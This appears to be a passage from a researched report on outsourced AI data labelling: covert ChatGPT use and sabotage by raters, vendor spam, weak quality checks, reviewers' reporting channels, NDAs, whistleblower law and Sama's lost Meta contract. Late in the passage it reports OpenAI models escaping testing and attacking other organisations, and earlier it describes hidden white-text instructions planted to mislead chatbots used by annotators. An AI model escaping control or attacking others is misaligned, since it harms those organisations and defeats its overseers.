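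Workers in the study also had little risk of losing pay for using ChatGPT. Prolific's clients paid for 99.6 per cent of the submissions that involved it, practically the same rate as for the others. Clients had made payment decisions on 60 ChatGPT submissions for tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI, and they paid for all 60.

#### OpenAI's contractors

AI companies appear to be stricter. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. All three said that they were forbidden to use AI, and one said that "tons" of people had been caught. One contractor who had lost the job said, "I just needed a little boost." Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

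The ban also covers skilled academic work. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), for which annotators compared AI-written research plans, reports that one of them was caught using a language model in a pilot. The researchers responded by adding white text, invisible on the page, that would give a chatbot misleading instructions if an annotator pasted in the whole task.

Companies also use AI feedback deliberately, so AI-written labels can be useful. But when a worker secretly uses AI, the company is paying for human judgment and may end up checking a model against labels that the same model wrote. Labels that seem to show ten people agreeing may also all come from one chatbot.

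A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose replies at random and sometimes picked the worst one as sabotage. This is harder to detect. Reversed labels distort the results twice as much as random ones. In the earlier example, if 10 per cent of labels were random, the observed preference for A would fall from 80 to 77 per cent, and if 10 per cent were reversed, it would fall to 74. The contractor doubted that their behaviour made much difference among hundreds of raters, which is probably true of one person acting alone.

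### Spam on vendors' projects

Fabrication can reach a much larger scale if a vendor hires quickly and checks little. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc., based on internal documents from Scale AI about Bulba Experts, a programme that was supposed to provide Google with specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors filled the programme with material described in the documents as spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from ChatGPT.

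A former manager in charge of approving work said that nobody verified contributors' degrees, and that another team had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the project. Many of the spammers reportedly got paid. Some disguised their location to get back in after the company removed them.

Scale AI said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before anything went to customers. The documents are good evidence that Scale AI received the spam, but not that it reached Google's models. They describe spam from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence about the company's checks today.

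Scale AI reportedly responded in part by barring or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This punished honest workers for where they lived, and spammers could get around it with the same software that had let others return.

### How vendors check the work

Vendors use several checks on labels, each with a weakness. They can mix in test questions with known answers, which expose people who click at random but work poorly for matters of taste. They can flag people who finish too fast, but this also catches skilled workers. They can have a second person review the work, but that person may know less than the first. A former Outlier worker with a business background told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer with no such background had marked their answer down. Managers suggested doing more tasks to raise the average, because appealing took too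 much work.

Checking raters' accuracy by comparing them with each other is inexpensive, but it rewards conformity. Someone who correctly spots a subtle error that four others missed will look like the inaccurate one. If the vendor then gives that person less work, random errors may fall while shared bias gets worse.

Software meant to detect AI writing is unreliable, and most of the answers it flags can be false positives when cheating is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 answers come from AI, it will flag 90 of those and 495 human ones, so 85 per cent of the flags will be wrong. If 30 per cent come from AI, only about 11 per cent of the flags will be wrong. A vendor usually doesn't know what share of its answers come from AI.

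Scale AI's supervisors on the Google project were told to use an AI detector called ZeroGPT. By contrast, OpenAI's contractors who check other people's work now must not use detectors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. They should judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", looking for signs such as repetitive wording, odd punctuation and very fast completion. They also must not tell people why they are under suspicion. This makes cheating harder to hide, but an honest worker who is suspected for using dashes, for example, can't answer the accusation without knowing what it is.

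Vendors sometimes ban workers by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the Scale AI files leaked in 2025 listed some workers as "mistakenly banned". When this happens, the client also loses a good rater.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend looking at each worker's record across many tasks. A pattern over 200 submissions is much stronger evidence of ChatGPT use than one suspicious paragraph. A few people accounted for most of the ChatGPT use in their study, so checking a small number of workers closely might catch most of it. A vendor could do this from finished work, without taking screenshots.

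### Pay, fatigue and distress

There is little evidence from AI work that tired, badly paid or upset people produce worse labels, though it seems obvious that they would. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI raters to different pay, hours or amounts of disturbing material and then compared the accuracy of their labels. The experiments on blurred images and softened text measured both mood and accuracy, but they varied how the material looked rather than people's hours or pay.

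The limited evidence suggests that higher pay alone would not stop fabrication. The Mechanical Turk workers in 2023 earned an estimated $15 an hour, and up to 46 per cent of their summaries seemed to come from AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was more common on tasks that paid more, even after they adjusted for how long the tasks took. Better pay may not be the cause, since well-paid tasks may involve more writing or harder questions, for which a chatbot is more useful.

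Higher pay could still make labels more accurate in other ways, by attracting more skilled reviewers or by letting reviewers afford to skip a task they don't understand. It would probably help most if the vendor also paid for the time a careful answer takes.

A vendor could cheaply test how time pressure, fatigue and distress affect accuracy. It already mixes questions with known answers into the work. It could give half its raters five minutes per task and the other half ten, at the same hourly pay, and compare their scores on those questions after a month. It could also compare scores from the first and last hours of a shift. To test the effect of distress, it could compare accuracy on harmless items after a disturbing batch and after an ordinary one, using people who already review disturbing material. Vendors may have run such tests privately, since the results would be commercially valuable.

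### Where outsourced labels are good enough

Outside workers can label data as well as experts, though poor labels are often blamed on outsourcing. A 2008 study by Snow and others, cited by Velutharambath and colleagues, found that the pooled judgments of non-experts could match expert quality on several language tasks. Any fluent reader could do these tasks. Pooling would not help non-doctors spot a wrong dose, because most of them would miss it.

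Selecting workers well matters at least as much as who employs them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers. In a small pilot, local students were right 80.8 per cent of the time, against 68.5 per cent for crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English, but the difference could have been due to chance. Crowdworkers cost $41 per 100 examples and the students $69, but the crowdworkers' cost rose to $93 when the researchers counted only usable answers. Better screening would have avoided much of that extra cost.

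Robert Sun, an engineer at the warehouse robotics firm Dexterity, told The Information that Scale AI's labels had seemed almost AI-generated. Dexterity switched from Scale AI to a smaller firm called Segments, which also passes much of the labelling to other companies but provides software that Dexterity's own staff can use to label images. Dexterity evidently didn't think outsourcing itself was the problem, but this is one customer's experience and doesn't establish that the new labels were better.

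Most of the faults described here could occur among a company's own employees. An in-house rater with five minutes for an essay would also skim it, and a manager at headquarters could also say "ask Gemini". Clients often write the instructions themselves, and a fact checker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that poor instructions caused perhaps 75 per cent of unusable work, though that number was a guess.

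Outsourcing makes labeling errors harder to find and correct. A vendor that competes for contracts on speed has a reason to set tight time limits, and one that is paid by volume has a reason not to check closely for spam. The client sees the finished labels but not how people produced them. The Google raters in Fortune's 2023 report could contact the company only through a comment box on each task, so a question that an employee could have settled by asking a colleague might never get an answer. Hundreds of raters could also misread the same instruction in the same way, and a majority vote among them would not reveal the error.

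## What reviewers cannot or do not report

A reviewer can label everything correctly and still not report the most important thing in a conversation. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he will punish his ex-wife tonight for leaving him, and asks for help wording a last message to her. The chatbot writes a clear message, free of flattery. A reviewer whose form asks only about style might correctly give it 5 out of 5. But the AI company would not learn from that score that a woman may be in danger, or that its chatbot helped write the threat.

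Candour in review work means reporting problems that reviewers were not asked about, such as a user they could identify, a person at risk, a faulty guideline or a dangerous output. A company can estimate how accurate its labels are by planting questions with known answers. Unreported problems are harder to measure, because a reviewer who notices a problem and decides not to report it submits the same form as one who noticed nothing.

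### Where a report can stop

A reviewer may be unable to report the man's message if the form has no place for it. The Sama workers who labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses had no way to flag clips they thought had been filmed without consent, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. A skip button is a poor substitute, because the same chat may go to another rater and nobody learns why the first one skipped it.

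Even if there is a way to report a problem, a rater on a platform that pays by the task earns nothing for ten minutes spent describing it. The rater may also worry about being marked as slow or difficult. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that a former employee known only as MAE accuses Meta and Sama, in a lawsuit, of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who did not comply. Workers who hear this allegation may become more careful even if it has not been proven.

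A rater who does report a problem usually tells a team leader at the vendor. The vendor has good reason to pass on reports that make it look diligent, such as one about an illegal image. It has less reason to tell its biggest client that the client's filter keeps failing or that the guidelines make no sense. Nobody has published figures on how many reports vendors hold back.

The rater could try to bypass the vendor, but only if they know who the client is. Someone who knows a project only as "Pillbox Bratwurst" can't call the AI company's hotline or tell a regulator which company to investigate.

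Even a report that reaches the AI company can go to the wrong team. Project Lily, for example, is separate from the teams that look for threats and self-harm. A manager who works on tone would have to recognise that the man's message was urgent and know which colleague to call.

### The channels at OpenAI

Project Lily's reviewers have one advantage over the Sama workers because their instructions tell them to escalate tasks that contain personal information, so they know such reports are welcome. That instruction is much less helpful to a reviewer who notices a faulty guideline, and faulty guidelines may be common. Tech Times UK reports that one reviewer said the rules constantly change and often contradict each other.

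OpenAI also has a general policy on reporting problems, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which applies to the company's "extended workforce", including contractors. It invites reports of unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards and gaps in testing. Anyone covered can take a safety concern to the compliance team at any time, or use a hotline that allows anonymous reports. The policy forbids retaliation.

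According to a footnote, contractors should report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI's staff or is an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". A contractor who sees colleagues sharing screenshots of users' chats would therefore report it first to the vendor, the company that the report would embarrass most.

It isn't always clear which route applies. Suppose a reviewer keeps seeing users' full names because the redaction filter misses them. The policy lists improper handling of user data as misconduct and "weaknesses in data governance" as a safety concern, so this problem could count as either. A sentence saying that contractors may bring any problem with users' data straight to OpenAI would remove the doubt.

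The process is also too slow for the man's message. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns. For emergencies, reviewers need a button on the task screen that immediately sends the chat to the safety team.

A crowdworker would find it hard to enforce a promise of no retaliation. If tasks stop coming a week after a worker makes a report, the worker can't tell whether the vendor is punishing them, an algorithm has lowered their rank, or the project has ended.

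### Reasons for secrecy

Reviewers should not be free to share whatever they see. Meta told Fortune (2025) that any unauthorised sharing or misuse of personal information violates its data policies, and users would want such a rule. After Google Assistant recordings leaked in 2019, for example, reporters used them to find some of the speakers. Sharing red-teaming results can be dangerous too, since anyone could reuse a prompt that reliably gets poisoning instructions out of a chatbot. Companies also have a commercial interest in keeping unreleased products secret, which is one innocent reason for code names.

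These reasons justify keeping chats, recordings, hostile prompts and product plans secret, but not what the job pays, how long raters get per task, how often a filter fails, or the fact that people review the recordings at all. The Sama workers who told the Swedish newspapers that the clips showed naked people didn't identify any user. But Sama's contracts typically included NDAs that discouraged staff from discussing what they reviewed, according to The Next Web. A cautious worker would have assumed that even this was forbidden.

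A fairer NDA would list what the worker must keep secret and state plainly that the worker may still talk to a doctor, a lawyer, a union or a regulator. Many workers will not know their legal rights, so a vague NDA can keep them from speaking even where a court would never enforce it.

Well-paid staff have faced similar restrictions. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained of aggressive tactics to stop workers from voicing concerns, including restrictive non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI had already said it would drop those agreements.

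### When the law overrides an NDA

The EU has the broadest protection. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, freelancers and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It applies to reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, which include privacy and consumer protection. A worker who reasonably believes a report is true and necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking an NDA, and no contract can waive this protection.

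A rater in Lisbon who sees that a filter keeps leaving users' names visible could report it to Portugal's data protection authority, whatever the NDA says. Going to a newspaper is riskier. According to OpenAI's summary of the rules, the law may protect public disclosure if an earlier report did not lead to proper action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or to evidence being hidden.

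Protection in the United States depends on the worker's status and on who receives the report:

- **Trade secrets.** A federal law of 2016 lets employees and contractors disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. It does not cover telling a journalist.
- **Working conditions.** Most private-sector employees have a right to discuss pay and conditions with each other, and an NDA can't remove it. Independent contractors don't have this right, so it matters again whether a platform has classified its annotators correctly.
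- **Catastrophic risks.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An outsourced rater who checks for emojis would almost certainly fall outside that group.

As of 2025, Kenya had no general whistleblower law, only narrower ones, such as one protecting people who report bribery. A worker in Nairobi might argue that the EU whistleblower directive covers reports about European users' data, but a European court would struggle to stop a Kenyan vendor from firing that worker.

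Most of these laws also protect only reports of lawbreaking. A filter that leaves names visible may breach data protection law, but a guideline that teaches a chatbot to flatter people is usually legal, and bad medical advice from a chatbot often is too. A reviewer who notices such a guideline or such advice has to rely on the AI company's willingness to listen.

### The end of Sama's glasses contract

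Sama employees described the glasses footage to Swedish newspapers, which published their report on 27 February 2026. Meta says it then paused the work to investigate the concerns and later cancelled Sama's contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees.

Sama first said that it had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi but that the talks had failed, according to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (2026). Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's Kenyan operation, said that "client programs evolve" in this industry (Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026)). Accounts of the notice period differ. The Next Web reports that workers got six days' notice, while The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan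 content moderator* (2026) dates the layoffs to the end of April.

Meta then said Sama did not meet its standards, but would not specify which ones. Sama rejected this, saying in a statement carried by NDTV, "At no point were we notified of any failure to meet those standards." Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers who had spoken out. He said the standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that allegation.

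The dates alone fit several explanations. Meta may have wanted to punish the workers or warn others. It may have found faults at Sama during the pause. It may have wanted to distance itself from a vendor that kept bringing it bad publicity, and HapaKenya (2026) connects the decision to legal and regulatory pressure on both companies. The Standard wrote that Meta had decided not to renew the contract. If so, the timing may partly reflect when the contract was due to expire.

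Meta's own account is more informative than the dates. If it paused the work because of the concerns and never resumed it, the newspaper report almost certainly contributed to the decision, but the motive is still unclear. Meta and Wambalo could be describing the same thing if the standard Sama failed to meet was keeping its staff from talking to reporters. Meta might call that protecting users' privacy, although the workers' published descriptions did not name the people in the clips.

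Documents could settle much of this, such as records of the contract's end date, any findings from the pause, and Meta's messages to Sama about who had spoken to the press. They may now be harder to get. According to Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, Sama told its creditors in November 2026 that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, and blamed lawsuits.

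Whatever Meta intended, other reviewers could conclude that speaking to a reporter puts their colleagues' jobs at risk as well as their own. The newspapers had interviewed more than 30 Sama employees, so most of the 1,108 had presumably never spoken to a reporter. Someone willing to risk their own job might still stay silent to protect a thousand colleagues.

### Whether better treatment would improve oversight

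People who campaign for reviewers sometimes argue that treating them better would also make AI safer. They reason that workers who feel secure would report more problems, that the reports would reach someone with power, and that this person would act. The argument depends on all three steps, and the evidence for each is thin.

No published study has measured whether AI reviewers report more when their employers treat them better. The closest evidence is an analogy from medicine. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing teams and found that better-led teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She attributed this to nurses in those teams being more willing to admit mistakes, not to their making more of them. Chat raters might behave similarly, but nurses work side by side and can see what happens to the patient, while a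 rater at home usually doesn't find out what happened to the user.

American pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports with the regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. The system encourages reports by making them safe and sending them to an organisation that can't punish the pilot, though it does nothing about pay or hours. AI reviewers could have something similar, although pilots are much harder to replace and have their own lives at stake.

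Some kinds of better treatment may not encourage reviewers to speak candidly. Higher pay could even discourage them, because the better a job is, the more a worker loses by being dismissed. The Next Web reports that the Sama workers felt they had few options partly because the job paid better than most alternatives. Guaranteed hours, paid time for writing reports and a right to appeal against a ban would more directly address the fear of speaking up.

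Good pay and status have not removed that fear at OpenAI. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom the company had fired wrote to its oversight bodies that former colleagues were now afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three have a stake in the dispute, and their letter doesn't measure how many people were afraid. But if experts with direct access to the company's leaders can be afraid to speak, contractors who can lose all their tasks overnight have more reason to be afraid.

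Badly treated workers also report problems, often to outsiders. In May 2023 an Appen worker wrote to the US Congress that the pace of the work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous", according to the article that Casilli reprints. Better treatment might therefore affect where workers raise concerns more than how many they raise. A union can also report a concern without naming the worker who raised it. More than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in Kenya in May 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

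The second step, getting the report to someone with power, depends little on how reviewers feel. In an invented example, reviewers notice 100 serious problems and report half of them, the vendor passes on 40 per cent of those reports, and the AI company acts on half of what it receives, so it fixes 10 problems. If better treatment raised the share that reviewers report to 90 per cent, the company would fix 18. If reviewers still reported half but a direct line carried 90 per cent of their reports to the company, it would fix about 22. With both changes, it would fix about 40.

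The third step can fail even when the warning comes from inside the company. Months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations, two employees emailed top executives about weak security. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives told them tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. These employees were not outsourced reviewers and their warning was about security, but it reached the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and deals promptly with issues people report.

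There is a separate process for threats from users, like the man's message. OpenAI says that when it detects a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversation and can ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many referrals came in time or whether any began with a contractor's report.

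The OpenAI team may not be able to handle many more cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that in May 2026 employees raised alarms inside OpenAI about failures to tell the police when users described plans for violence. If hundreds of contractors began to flag every worrying chat, an understaffed team would take longer to reach the most urgent ones. More reporting would help only if the company also hired people to read the reports.

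AI companies could test the whole reporting chain fairly cheaply by planting chats that contain an invented person's full name and address among reviewers' ordinary work. They could then count how many reviewers report them, how many of those reports reach the company and how long they take. They could also randomly give some teams guaranteed hours and paid reporting time, and others a direct line to the company, and compare the results. A planted address would upset reviewers far less than a planted threat, but it would not test how well the system handles an emergency.
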